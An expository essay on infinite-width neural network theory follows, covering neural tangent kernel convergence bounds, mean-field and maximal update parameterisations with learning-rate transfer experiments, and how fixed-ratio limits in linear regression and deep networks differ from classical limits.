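The theorem's truth is the easiest part to settle, because the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof in Zhu (2026), *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*. Lean accepts a theorem only if each step of its proof follows from the definitions and from results it has already checked. The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, a smooth, bounded activation function such as tanh, and neurons that start in mirrored pairs so that the initial output is zero. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability the sum of squared errors shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2), where λ₀ is a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel on the training data.

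The hard step looks circular. The kernel stays nearly constant if the weights move little, the weights move little if the errors shrink quickly, and the errors shrink quickly if the kernel stays nearly constant. The proof resolves this by considering the first moment at which the weights would leave a small region around their starting values, and showing that they never leave it. Zhu assumed the bound on the weights' movement in the version submitted for review, but the final version proves it.

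The width that the theorem requires is enormous. Zhu calculated it for small sets of random inputs and a failure probability of 1%.

| Training examples | Numbers per input | Width for the kernel to start near its limit | Width for it to stay there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 1.8–2.7 × 10⁸ | 2.5–5.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 32 | 16 | 3.9–9.0 × 10⁸ | 1.0–5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

With targets of size 1, the width in the last column is about 450,000 × n⁴/λ₀⁴, where n is the number of examples. For n = 16 and λ₀ = 0.05, that is about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ neurons.

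### Why a proof asks for more width than a network needs

Despite these figures, a network with a thousand neurons may still behave like the limit. A proof bounds each source of error by something simpler and larger, then multiplies the bounds together. The resulting width is enough, but agreement may begin far below it. Coin tosses show a similar gap. Suppose someone wants the share of heads from a fair coin to fall within 0.05 of one half in 95% of runs. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, guarantees this for 2,000 tosses. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the fact that each toss is 0 or 1, guarantees it for 738, but 400 are enough.

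Zhu gives a direct example from network theory. One step of the proof shows that the initial kernel is close to its limit. The standard version of that step bounds the variance of the neurons' contributions by their largest possible size. For 32 examples and a tolerance of 0.3, estimating the variance itself reduces the required width from 1.7 million neurons to between 14,000 and 18,000, a factor of about a hundred, with the same network and data. However, the improvement affects only this step and does not change the 10¹⁶ in the table.

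Bounds on training speed can be just as loose. The standard bound assumes that all the error shrinks at the rate set by the smallest eigenvalue. If both targets in the two-input example were 1, all the error would lie in the pattern with eigenvalue 1.8. At t = 2 the squared error would be 0.07% of its initial value, but the bound would guarantee only that it was at most 45%. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) compares the standard bound with measured training curves and looks for a tighter bound that matches the curves.

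### Error bounds and small experiments

Recent work gives rates of convergence to the limit, which are more informative than a single sufficient width. For untrained networks, Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026) prove in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* that the distance to the Gaussian process is at most a constant times 1/√m. Their theorem also covers recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at each time step, and, under further conditions, a form of the attention layers used in language models. Trevisan had already proved a faster rate of 1/m for fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer.

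Training makes it harder to bound the distance between a finite network and its Gaussian process limit. In *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025) bound the squared distance at any given training time by a term of order (log m)/m, where m is the network's width, plus a term that grows as the eighth power of the time. The second term is negligible in a wide enough network, provided that the training time grows no faster than some power of the width. The bound is not uniform in training time or over test inputs, and its constants have no stated values, so nobody can use it to calculate how wide a particular network has to be.

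The accompanying experiments suggest that networks begin to match the limit at small widths when the problem is easy. Mosig García and colleagues trained 10,000 networks at each of several widths between 2 and 256 on a single example, and the distance to the limit fell roughly as a power of the width. With 700 and 1,000 neurons and two training examples, the limiting process approximated the trained networks well. But one or two examples are a very weak test, because the bounds get worse as the number of examples grows and the smallest eigenvalue shrinks.

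*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the squared gap between a network with several hidden layers and the infinite-width kernel method. The bound grows as the fourth power of training time and shrinks as 1/m, where m is the network's width, so training for twice as long requires sixteen times the width to keep the same guarantee. In the paper's experiment, networks with 64, 128, 256 and 512 neurons per layer learned a simple polynomial of five variables. As the width grew, the gap shrank and the networks' test errors approached the kernel's.

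The output weights of the network in this theorem also start in mirrored pairs, which cancel the contribution of every hidden layer except the last to the initial kernel. Training in the limit therefore amounts to adjusting the last hidden layer on top of random earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues also show that, for targets that suit the kernel, such networks learn from n examples as efficiently as any method can. If the target is just smooth enough for the kernel to represent and the kernel's eigenvalues may shrink slowly, the width sufficient for this result grows as n^(5/2), or about 30 million for 1,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

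### Tests on image classifiers

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of finite networks with the kernels of their infinite versions in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020). They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 neurons. The convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, had eight layers with 512 filters each. In the basic setting, they trained the networks with small steps and no penalty on the weights, as the theory assumes.

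The fully connected kernels were more accurate than the finite networks. Averaging the predictions of several networks with different random initial weights closed the gap, which suggests that the networks did worse mainly because their predictions varied with those weights. Finite convolutional networks that average their features over the whole image before classifying it were more accurate than the corresponding kernels. Averaging several of these networks widened their lead, so variation from the initial weights can't explain it.

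Common training practices also made networks depart from the theory. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, but the theory applies only if they stay near their starting values. Large training steps take the network out of the region where it is nearly linear. Each practice typically improved accuracy by one or two percentage points, and making a network wider does not by itself remove either departure.

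Unexpectedly, the kernel of the untrained Gaussian process, which corresponds to training only the last layer, usually classified images better than the tangent kernel did. So even when a kernel matches or beats a network, its accuracy is weak evidence that the tangent kernel describes how the network learns.

In *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, Samarin, Roth and Belius (2020) tested two well-known image classifiers, AlexNet and LeNet. Both deviated significantly from the kernel models derived from their own initial weights, but wider versions deviated less, as expected if the theorem is true but the standard versions are too narrow for it to apply.

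Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) are more critical in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*. They tested two conditions that hold at infinite width and together guarantee fast training by natural gradient descent. The first is that the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel on the training data is positive. In fully connected networks with 16 training examples, this eigenvalue rose sharply at a width of about 500. The second limits how much the outputs' sensitivity to the weights may change near the starting point. This condition failed even at a width of 10 million with one hidden layer. For a convolutional network trained on 400 images, the measured change exceeded the limit by many orders of magnitude, and more data made it worse. For one hidden layer of width m, the change should in theory shrink only as m^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times the width.

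The condition in this test is sufficient but not necessary for fast training, and Wenger and colleagues checked it at random points around the initial weights rather than along the path that training takes. When the condition fails, the guarantee does not apply, but the trained network may still match the kernel's prediction. Their direct comparison is better evidence. A regression network with 128 neurons per layer gave very different predictions and uncertainties from its infinite limit, and making it ten times wider did not narrow the gap much.

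Together, the experiments support the kernel description for fairly wide networks that learn simple targets in small steps, but not for image classifiers trained in the usual way.

### Fixed features and the need for data

A network's features are the outputs of its hidden neurons, which the last layer combines into an answer. In the kernel regime each feature changes by only about 1/√m during training, so the features remain essentially random functions of the input. Practitioners routinely reuse features learned on one task for another, which would be pointless if training had left them random. This is the main reason to doubt that the limit explains deep learning.

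Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, makes this objection to infinite Bayesian networks, which average over many possible weights instead of training one set. The architecture fixes their kernel in advance, so the data cannot change how they represent inputs. Aitchison shows in a small example that a finite network's flexibility helps when the assumed model is wrong. He also describes an infinite network with a few narrow layers, which remains flexible. Whether an infinite network loses this flexibility therefore depends on which layers grow. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) cites several authors who had concluded that the infinite-width limit cannot explain the success of deep networks. According to Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, theorists have since shifted from the lazy regime to feature learning.

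Fixed features also mean that learning takes a lot of data. The limiting kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle between them, so it has no preferred direction. Suppose the inputs are random points on a sphere in 100 dimensions, and the target is a cubic function of a single direction, chosen so that no polynomial of lower degree explains any of it. Rotating that direction produces targets that span a space of 171,600 dimensions, and the kernel has no bias toward any of them. After n examples, every prediction is a combination of n functions, one for each example. On average, the kernel method can therefore capture at most a share n/171,600 of the target's variance, which is about 10% with 17,000 examples.

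A learner that could turn its neurons towards the right direction would need to find only about a hundred numbers. Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues proved general results of this kind in 2021. The argument assumes that inputs have no preferred direction, which isn't true of photographs, so we can't use it to work out how much data a real classifier needs. There is less evidence from real networks. Wenger and colleagues mention in passing, citing other work, that the tangent kernel is poor at predicting how the performance of finite networks improves with scale.

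### In defence of the kernel limit

Defenders of the limit can cite a 2020 formula by Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan that predicts how the average test error of kernel regression falls as examples are added. The formula uses the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's components along the eigenvectors, and it agreed with experiments on kernels and on sufficiently wide networks. Few other theories of neural networks predict a whole learning curve. The prediction that the cubic example requires a lot of data is therefore wrong only for networks that leave the kernel regime.

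Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model a little further on a new task, is a more practical case. The weights start out useful and may not have to move far. Sadhika Malladi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a language model often followed kernel dynamics when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. This supports the linear approximation, but the kernel comes from a trained model, and the theory of random infinite networks does not explain the features that model has already learned.

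St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, dispute the premise that features stay fixed. In their experiments, the change in each hidden neuron vanished as the width grew, but the combined change of the last hidden layer did not. They also prove that this layer does not stay constant. These results are consistent with the derivation above. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, changes of 0.01 each move the layer's output a Euclidean distance of 1, and in a layer of a million, changes of 0.001 do the same. But the overall size of the output also grows, from about 100 to about 1,000, so the relative change falls from 1% to 0.1%. The network can be said to learn features if change is measured by total distance, but it learns almost none by the relative measure. The kernel is constant in the limit either way.

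St-Arnaud and colleagues make a stronger argument about depth. In the limit of infinite depth, the kernel of an infinitely wide network takes the same value for all pairs of distinct inputs, and the fully trained network gives the same output at every input outside the training set. Earlier authors had concluded that the kernel limit is trivial at great depth. St-Arnaud and colleagues prove that the output remains well behaved if the depth and the stopping time grow at suitable rates with the number of examples. The trivial result therefore comes from sending depth or training time to infinity without increasing the amount of data to match. They still take the width to infinity first, so their result does not cover networks whose depth is comparable to their width, where the kernel varies from one random initialization to the next.

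## Infinitely wide networks that learn features

Dividing a network's output by its width m, instead of by √m as in the kernel regime, gives an infinite-width limit in which features still change during training. Theorists call this the mean-field scaling, after a method in physics that replaces the interactions among many particles with a single average effect. Several groups worked it out for one hidden layer around 2018. Yang and Hu proposed a version for deep networks in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), and it has become the best-known practical product of infinite-width theory.

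### One training step under both scalings

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons, and its weights all start at a size of about 1. A step of gradient descent changes each weight by the learning rate (a setting that scales the step) times the current error times the weight's effect on the output. Suppose also that the error is 1 and the step should change the output by about 1.

| Approximate size at m = 10,000 | Output divided by √m | Output divided by m |
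|---|---|---|
| Random output before training | 1 | 0.01 |
| Effect of one weight on the output | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate needed | 1 | 10,000 |
| Movement of each weight | 0.01 | 1 |

The first column shows the kernel regime, where the weights move less as the network gets wider. In the second column, each weight has one hundredth as much effect on the output, so it has to move by about its own size, whatever the width.

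The effect on the tangent kernel can be calculated exactly in a very simple case. Suppose the activation function leaves its input unchanged, the only training example has input 1 and target 1, and the output starts at 0. Each of the m neurons has an input weight w and an output weight a, and the kernel is the average of a² + w² over the neurons, which starts at 2. If the steps are very small, training multiplies a + w by the same factor in every neuron and divides a − w by that factor, so the product of their mean squares stays at its initial value of 4. When the output reaches 1, the kernel is therefore 2√(1 + 1/m) under the 1/√m scaling and 2√2 under the 1/m scaling. At a width of 10,000, the two values are 2.0001 and 2.83. The kernel description, which treats the kernel as fixed, becomes exact in the infinite-width limit under the 1/√m scaling, but not under the 1/m scaling, where the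 kernel grows by 41% at any width.

### Two kinds of limit

A parameterisation is a rule for scaling a network's initial weights, the factors that multiply them and its learning rates as the network gets wider. Yang and Hu studied all such rules that use powers of the width. They excluded those under which activations or outputs grow without bound and those under which the output never changes. Every remaining rule has an infinite-width limit in which either the features change or the network follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The theorem assumes an activation function such as tanh and a number of training steps that does not grow with the width.

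A finite network therefore has no single infinite-width limit. A network with 1,000 neurons per layer belongs to some sequences of widening networks whose limit is a kernel method and to others whose limit learns features, and nothing about the network itself determines which sequence to use. Similarly, a thin magnetic film belongs both to sequences with two-dimensional limits and to sequences with three-dimensional limits.

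The sharp division also exists only at infinite width. Suppose we divide the output by m^0.99 and adjust the learning rate so that a step still changes the output by about 1. Each weight then moves by about m^(−0.01), which tends to zero, so by the theorem this rule is in the kernel regime. But at a width of 10,000, the weights still move 91% as far as under the 1/m scaling. This figure would fall to 1% only at a width of 10²⁰⁰.

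Changing the factor that multiplies a network's output can move the network between the two kinds of behaviour, even at a fixed width. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. With a small output factor, the neurons' weights grew and turned towards the directions of the three target neurons. With a factor 300 times larger, the weights hardly moved, even though the error fell.

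Yang and Hu also proved that in the kernel limit, training first on one task gives no advantage over starting the next from random weights, even if the second round of training adjusts the whole network. They then calculated the feature-learning limit exactly for two small tasks that depend on learned features. These were Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers and can be tested on analogies such as "man is to woman as what is to queen", and learning to recognise handwritten characters from a handful of examples. On both tasks the feature-learning limit beat the kernel limits and the finite networks, and the finite networks came closer to it as they got wider, so the limit was a good guide to the effect of adding width. In the Word2Vec test, the kernel limit placed the names of American cities and states essentially at random, while the feature-learning limit separated the two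 groups.

### The maximal update parameterisation

Most deep-learning software uses the standard parameterisation, in which a layer's initial weights are scaled by one over the square root of its number of inputs, and all layers share one learning rate. This keeps activations at a sensible size before training, but not after the first step. For example, in a network with one hidden layer and no activation function, a step with a learning rate of 1 adds a multiple of each neuron's input weight to its output weight. This changes the output by a multiple of the sum of the squared input weights, which is about 10,000 in a network of 10,000 neurons. A learning rate of 1/10,000 reduces this change to about 1, but the input weights, which start at a size of about 1, then move by only about a millionth, so the features barely change.

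Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* distinguishes the initial weights in every layer from the changes that training makes to them. The contributions of the initial weights mostly cancel, while those of the changes add up because training computes the changes from the same activations that they multiply. For example, 10,000 contributions of size 1 sum to about 100 if they mostly cancel and to 10,000 if they add up. In a network of large width m, the weights of a middle layer should therefore start at a size of about 1/√m but change by only about 1/m per step.

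The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, applies this reasoning to every layer, so that training changes each layer's activations as much as possible while keeping them bounded as width increases. With one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling. The table gives its prescriptions for making a network four times as wide when training with Adam, an optimiser that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step.

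| Weights | Initial size under μP | Initial size, standard | Learning rate under μP | Learning rate, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Middle | halved | halved | divided by 4 | unchanged |
| Output | divided by 4 | halved | divided by 4 | unchanged |

Features can change even though most weights barely do. In a middle layer with 10,000 neurons, a weight of 0.01 moves by about 0.0001, or 1%. But 10,000 such movements in a consistent direction are enough to change the next layer's activations substantially.

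### From a narrow network to a wide one

Engineers choose a learning rate by training a model several times with different values, which is too expensive for the largest models. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues proposed tuning a narrow model and copying its settings to a wide one. They justify this by analogy with multiplying a sum of n random signs by a number c so that the result has a typical size of 1. The best c is 0.1 for 100 signs and 0.01 for 10,000, so using the first value for the longer sum makes the result ten times too large. If c is written as α/√n, however, the best α is 1 in both cases. Similarly, the best learning rate should approach a fixed value as width grows if every setting that depends on width is scaled by the right power of the width.

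In tests on image classifiers with two hidden layers and widths from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten under the standard parameterisation but hardly changed under μP. In language models, settings generally carried over to larger models once the small model had a width of about 256 and had trained for about 5,000 steps. Settings that limit overfitting, such as weight decay, were an exception, because their best values also depend on the amount of data.

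The existence of a limit doesn't explain why it is useful to copy the learning rate from a narrow network to a wide one. If the narrow network had converged to the limit, it would perform as well as the wide one, so there would be no need to train the wide one. Copying helps only if the best learning rate converges at a width where the network's accuracy is still far from its limit. The limit theorem doesn't establish this because it gives no convergence rates here, and *Tensor Programs V* calls it a theoretical puzzle. Simon and colleagues cite later work suggesting that a few statistics of the network stabilise quickly with width and approximately determine the best settings, but they say the theory still doesn't fully account for how well the method works.

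### The GPT-3 experiment

The most prominent test in 2022 used a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model of width 256 with about 40 million parameters. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model once. The large model's loss on held-out text, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, was 1.98 with the copied settings and 2.03 in a new run with GPT-3's original settings. Across the full set of evaluations, the model with the copied settings was comparable to the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters, although it did worse than the new run on one test that gave the models several worked examples.

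*Tensor Programs V* reports two flaws in the comparison. The new run was supposed to encode word positions the same way as the μP model, but by mistake it used GPT-3's older method. The μP model kept diverging for numerical reasons, so the researchers trained it with 32-bit numbers, while the comparison run used 16-bit numbers. Either difference could have contributed to the gap of 0.05. The experiment is good evidence that the copied settings were usable at this size, but weak evidence about how much they improved the model.

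A smaller test on German–English translation was better designed because it gave both methods the same computing budget and repeated each search 25 times. This budget allowed five trial settings on the full 40-million-parameter model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. The median translation score was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with settings copied from the narrower model, and the difference was much larger in the worst quarter of searches. Copying settings under the standard parameterisation made training diverge.

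### Agreement across widths

A more direct test of the limit compares what networks of different widths have learned. Nikhil Vyas and colleagues did this in a 2023 paper, which three of them later described in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024). They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-5M and ImageNet, which each contain more than a million images, and language models on Wikipedia text. For each task, they trained networks of several widths under μP.

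Above a certain width, the curves of loss against training time began to coincide, as did the networks' outputs for individual test examples and their internal activations. This makes it unlikely that the networks reached similar losses in different ways. For simple tasks the agreement lasted throughout training, but for ImageNet and language modelling the differences between widths grew as training went on.

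Averaging several narrow networks with different initial weights reduced the differences but didn't remove them, and a single wide network still did better than the average of narrow ones. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that most of the gap to the infinite network comes from systematic bias rather than random variation. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that averaging closed the gap for fully connected kernels.

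Two networks of neighbouring widths can also nearly agree while both are far from the infinite-width limit. If the finite-size error shrinks as 1/m, where m is the width, doubling the width halves the error, so a small difference between the two networks implies a small remaining error. But if the error shrinks as m^(−0.1), doubling the width reduces it by only 7%, and halving it takes about a thousand times the width. The evidence is therefore strongest for simple tasks and early training, where networks agree across the widest range of widths and quantities.

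### Learning rates that theory called unstable

Many networks train well under the standard parameterisation with learning rates that infinite-width theory rules out. According to the theory, the learning rate must shrink as 1/m, where m is the width, to keep the outputs bounded, and the features then stay fixed during training. In practice the best learning rate falls more slowly with width, and very wide networks still learn features. In 2025 Moritz Haas and colleagues argued that theorists had excluded the relevant limit by defining stability too strictly, and that finite width does not fully explain the discrepancy.

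Their point can be reconstructed from the sizes of one step of ordinary gradient descent in a network with two hidden layers.

| Learning rate | Change in second-layer features | Change in outputs | At m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/m | 1/√m | 1 | 0.01 and 1 |
| 1/√m | 1 | √m | 1 and 100 |

With the larger learning rate, the features change by a useful amount, but the outputs grow with width. Whether this ruins training depends on the loss function. Under squared error, an output that is wrong by 100 produces a correction 100 times as large as an output that is wrong by 1, so the next step increases the error. Classifiers and language models usually train with cross-entropy, which first turns the outputs into probabilities. The correction to each output is then the difference between the predicted probability and the correct one, which is never larger than 1, so the outputs can grow without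 destabilising the rest of the network.

Haas and colleagues call this controlled divergence and prove that it also has an infinite-width limit in which features change. In their experiments, which covered several optimisers, architectures and kinds of data, networks trained with cross-entropy tolerated the larger learning rates but those trained with squared error did not, as the analysis predicts.

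Yang and Hu dismissed unstable parameterisations as having no practical interest because their values eventually exceed what a computer can store. When outputs grow as √m, where m is the width, a single step would not push them past the 16-bit limit of 65,504 until the width reached about four billion (ignoring constant factors). Yang and Hu's classification is correct in the infinite-width limit, but it excluded a regime that works at every width anyone uses. Infinite-width theory still holds, but the standard parameterisation is no longer an example of a network that can only be lazy or unusable.

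### Weight decay and the explanation of transfer

Atli Kosson and colleagues raised a more serious problem for μP in 2025. μP relies on the assumption that weight updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than the initial weights do. In their experiments on language models and other large networks, this held only briefly at the start of training. They argue that for the rest of training, weight decay is what keeps learning rates transferable.

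At each step, weight decay usually shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is a decay setting. The updates make the weights larger. If successive updates point in unrelated directions, the two effects balance when the size of an update is √(2ηλ) times the size of the weights. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, each step then changes the weights by about 1.4%, and reaching this balance takes on the order of 5,000 steps.

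If the network is made 16 times as wide, μP divides the learning rate for the middle layers by 16. With λ unchanged, the relative update after the balance falls to 0.35%. If the engineer multiplies λ by 16 to compensate, it returns to 1.4%. This compensated version, known as independent weight decay, works better in practice, and good transfer under μP depends on it. But it gives the wide network the same relative updates as the narrow one, although μP was designed to make them four times smaller.

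Equal relative updates are the right choice if updates no longer line up with the inputs better than the weights do. On this account, the smaller learning rate matters mainly at the start, before weight decay has taken effect. It works like a warm-up, the common practice of starting with small steps and increasing them. Kosson and colleagues were able to largely replace μP's scaling with a modified warm-up schedule, as one would expect if they are right.

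Successful transfer shows that the recipe works, and before 2022 engineers had no recipe that worked as reliably, but it doesn't by itself show that the infinite-width limit explains why. A correct prediction supports a theory's account of the mechanism only if the prediction depended on that account. Here, the assumption behind the derivation fails for most of training, and another mechanism produces the same result. The limit still helps explain the early steps, where wrong scaling can make a wide network diverge at once, but it explains less about the final learning rate. The experiments with warm-up test the explanation better than further demonstrations of transfer would, because they change the supposed cause and check whether the effect remains.

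In a 2026 assessment, Simon and colleagues still treat μP as a major success of theory, but they concede that its justification is asymptotic and that the widths of practical models are far smaller than the sizes of their data sets. This concession is about the size of real networks, whereas the objection from weight decay would apply even to much wider ones if they trained for as long.

### The Discretization Hypothesis

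Much of this work rests on a belief that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis: most practical networks are noisy, finite versions of infinite ones. They compare a network to a numerical weather forecast, or any other calculation that divides continuous space into a grid. A finer grid takes more computation and reduces the error, but it approximates the same equations. In a network, width and depth would correspond to the grid's resolution, and the learning rate and the amount of data might play similar roles.

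(The comparison with a grid is theirs. The weather is only an example.)

They list the hypothesis among the field's open problems and do not claim to have proved it or even made it precise. If it is true, finite size typically makes a network worse but saves data, memory and computation. They say that evidence of a general benefit from finite-size effects that cannot be achieved any other way would falsify it.

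Lee and colleagues found that finite convolutional networks classified images better than their infinite kernels, which seems to be a benefit of being finite. But an infinite network under μP can also learn features, so finite width isn't the only way to get this benefit. Someone defending the hypothesis that infinite limits explain finite networks can answer any new counterexample the same way, by proposing a limit that nobody has tried. The hypothesis would be easier to test if it specified in advance the limit, the quantity that should converge, and the width at which that quantity should be close to its limiting value.

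Passing the proposed test would not show that practical networks are close to the limit. Wider networks could always perform better and still approach the limit so slowly that no practical network resembles it. In the 2022 experiments on four-layer GPT-3-style models, performance kept improving up to a width of 32,768, apart from one brief stretch of training. That fits the hypothesis, but it also means that the narrower networks had not yet converged, and how wide a network must be to approximate the limit well depends on the question being asked.

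### Whether structure survives infinite width

Researchers who want to understand the mechanisms inside a trained network also worry that averaging over infinitely many neurons might erase the specific arrangement of neurons that a narrow network may use to solve a problem. On online forums in 2026, several of them argued that averaging doesn't have to erase it.

The simplest argument for mean-field scaling is to copy neurons. If each neuron in a network with one hidden layer is replaced with 100 identical copies, the sum over neurons and the width m both become 100 times larger. Under the 1/m scaling, the output therefore stays the same. Under the 1/√m scaling, the output would become ten times larger unless the output weights shrank, and they would have to keep shrinking as the width grew. Mean-field (1/m) scaling therefore lets an infinitely wide network compute any function that a narrow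 one can, without shrinking the weights.

A random sample of neurons from a very wide network can also approximate the whole network. If we keep 10,000 neurons and the neurons' contributions have a standard deviation of 1, the average contribution changes by about 0.01. This fails if the network depends on a few exceptional neurons, because a random sample of 1% of the neurons has a 99% chance of missing any particular one. In deep networks, sampling errors can also build up from layer to layer, and known bounds on these errors get exponentially worse with depth.

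Copying shows that a suitable wide network exists, but not that training would find it. Dmitry and Lauren's *Mean field sequence* offers evidence about training from modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder, as on a clock face. Small networks solve this with a trigonometric trick, while known kernel methods only memorise the examples. Noa Rubin and colleagues used a mean-field calculation at infinite width to derive the trick, the statistical distribution of the weights, and the amount of data at which the network stops memorising. Their predictions matched large finite networks very precisely. The calculation assumes Bayesian learning, so it doesn't directly describe gradient descent.

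Dmitry and Lauren also tested the assumption that each neuron responds only to the combined effect of the others. They trained a wide network on a function of two numbers, and its neurons' weights formed a cloverleaf pattern. Then they trained 2,048 single neurons separately, each against the output of the finished network. Together, these neurons formed the same pattern and had a very similar loss. When they repeated this with a network closer to the kernel regime, the patterns did not match.

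Whether a finite network is in the kernel or the feature-learning regime is a question of degree, and the experiment with 200 neurons answers it by measuring how far the features have moved. Some researchers think the question makes no sense for real models, since the theorems that separate the two regimes require unrealistically large widths. They would rather ask which mechanisms in a finite network resemble which limit. This is a useful correction, but they go too far in rejecting the original question.

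A sceptic who had reviewed Simon and colleagues' paper partly accepted this view in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The sceptic credits mean-field theory and μP with cumulative progress and experimentally confirmed predictions, but maintains that neither explains why networks with far more parameters than they need still do well on new data, or which features they will learn. A commenter added that μP merely solves for the settings that keep activations at a stable size. That is a fair description of the learning-rate results, but the modular-addition calculation also predicts which features a network will learn on one small task.

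## Width, depth and data growing together

Most infinite-width theory sends the width to infinity while depth and the amount of data stay fixed. In practice, several of these quantities are large at once, so a theorist has to decide how they grow relative to each other. Each choice places the same finite system in a different infinite sequence, and the predictions can differ by a factor of two or a hundred. Linear regression is a good first example because statisticians know the exact answer for every finite size.

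### Two hundred samples and a hundred unknowns

Linear regression models an output as a weighted sum of p inputs plus random noise. Least squares estimates the p unknown weights from n samples by minimizing the total squared error on those samples. Suppose the inputs are independent and standard normal, with n = 200 and p = 100. The estimated weights predict new outputs less accurately than the true weights would, and the excess error is the average increase in squared error, measured here in units of the noise variance.

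The classical limit keeps the number of unknowns, p, fixed while the number of samples, n, grows. The excess error goes to zero, but n times the excess error goes to p, so the estimate for p = 100 and n = 200 is p/n, or 0.5. If p grows with n so that the ratio γ = p/n stays at one half, the excess error tends to γ/(1 − γ), which is 1.0. The exact value is p/(n − p − 1), or 100/99. Leo Breiman and David Freedman derived this formula in 1983, and Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, extended it to problems with more unknowns than samples.

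The classical limit leaves out half the excess error because accidental correlations between the inputs disappear in that limit. The excess error is p/n times the average of 1/λ, where the λ are the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix (the table of how strongly each pair of inputs varies together in the sample). If p stays fixed as n grows, the eigenvalues all approach their true value of 1. But with half as many inputs as samples, they spread out between about 0.09 and 2.9 however large n is, and the average of 1/λ is 2.

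| Unknowns, with 200 samples | Prediction with unknowns fixed | Prediction with ratio fixed | Exact excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 180 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| 198 | 0.99 | 99 | 198 |

The two formulas nearly agree for small γ, so the fixed-ratio formula works just about as well when there are only two unknowns. But like the other formula, it fails near p = n, and with 198 unknowns it gives half the true value.

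### The peak where samples equal unknowns

When p is n − 1, n or n + 1, the expected error is infinite. For larger p, infinitely many sets of weights fit the samples perfectly, and the usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. The error from noise is then n/(p − n − 1), so it falls again as p grows. With 400 weights and 200 samples, the error from noise is 1.005, but this method also loses about half of the signal because 200 samples can't determine 400 weights.

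The peak also means that more data can make predictions worse. With 100 unknowns, noise contributes 1.02 to the excess error at 50 samples and 98 at 98 samples, and the expected error becomes infinite at 99. The noise contribution falls to 1.01 at 200 samples. The classical limit shows only this final decline. A well-chosen penalty on large weights removes the peak, so the peak is a feature of this estimation method rather than a general law about data.

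The expected error can be infinite even when each particular data set gives a finite error. With 100 samples and 100 unknowns, the typical excess error is a few hundred times the noise variance. The average is infinite because of rare data sets in which some combination of the inputs hardly varies, which makes an eigenvalue almost zero. *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) points out that the fixed-ratio limit gives only a first-order prediction of the error, while small eigenvalues can dominate the probability of a very large error. A limit can be accurate for typical outcomes but not for rare ones, as with the normal approximation to coin tosses.

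*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) extends the fixed-ratio result to finite n and p for a wider class of inputs. Its bound on the error in the noise term shrinks as n^(−1/7), so halving the bound takes 128 times as much data. For normal inputs with n = 200 and p = 100, the formula is already within about 1%, so the bound greatly overstates the actual error.

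### Depth divided by width

In a plain network, each layer receives only the previous layer's output. Here the activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and a layer's signal is the sum of its squared outputs. With the usual random initial weights, each layer of width m multiplies the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/m. If the weights are normally distributed, these factors are independent, so after L layers the mean of the squared signal is (1 + 5/m)^L, or roughly e^(5L/m), times the square of the mean signal.

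If the width goes to infinity first, every factor becomes exactly 1, and the signal stays constant at any depth. If depth and width grow together, the small fluctuations in the factors accumulate.

| Width | Depth | Depth divided by width | Standard deviation of signal, relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 12 |

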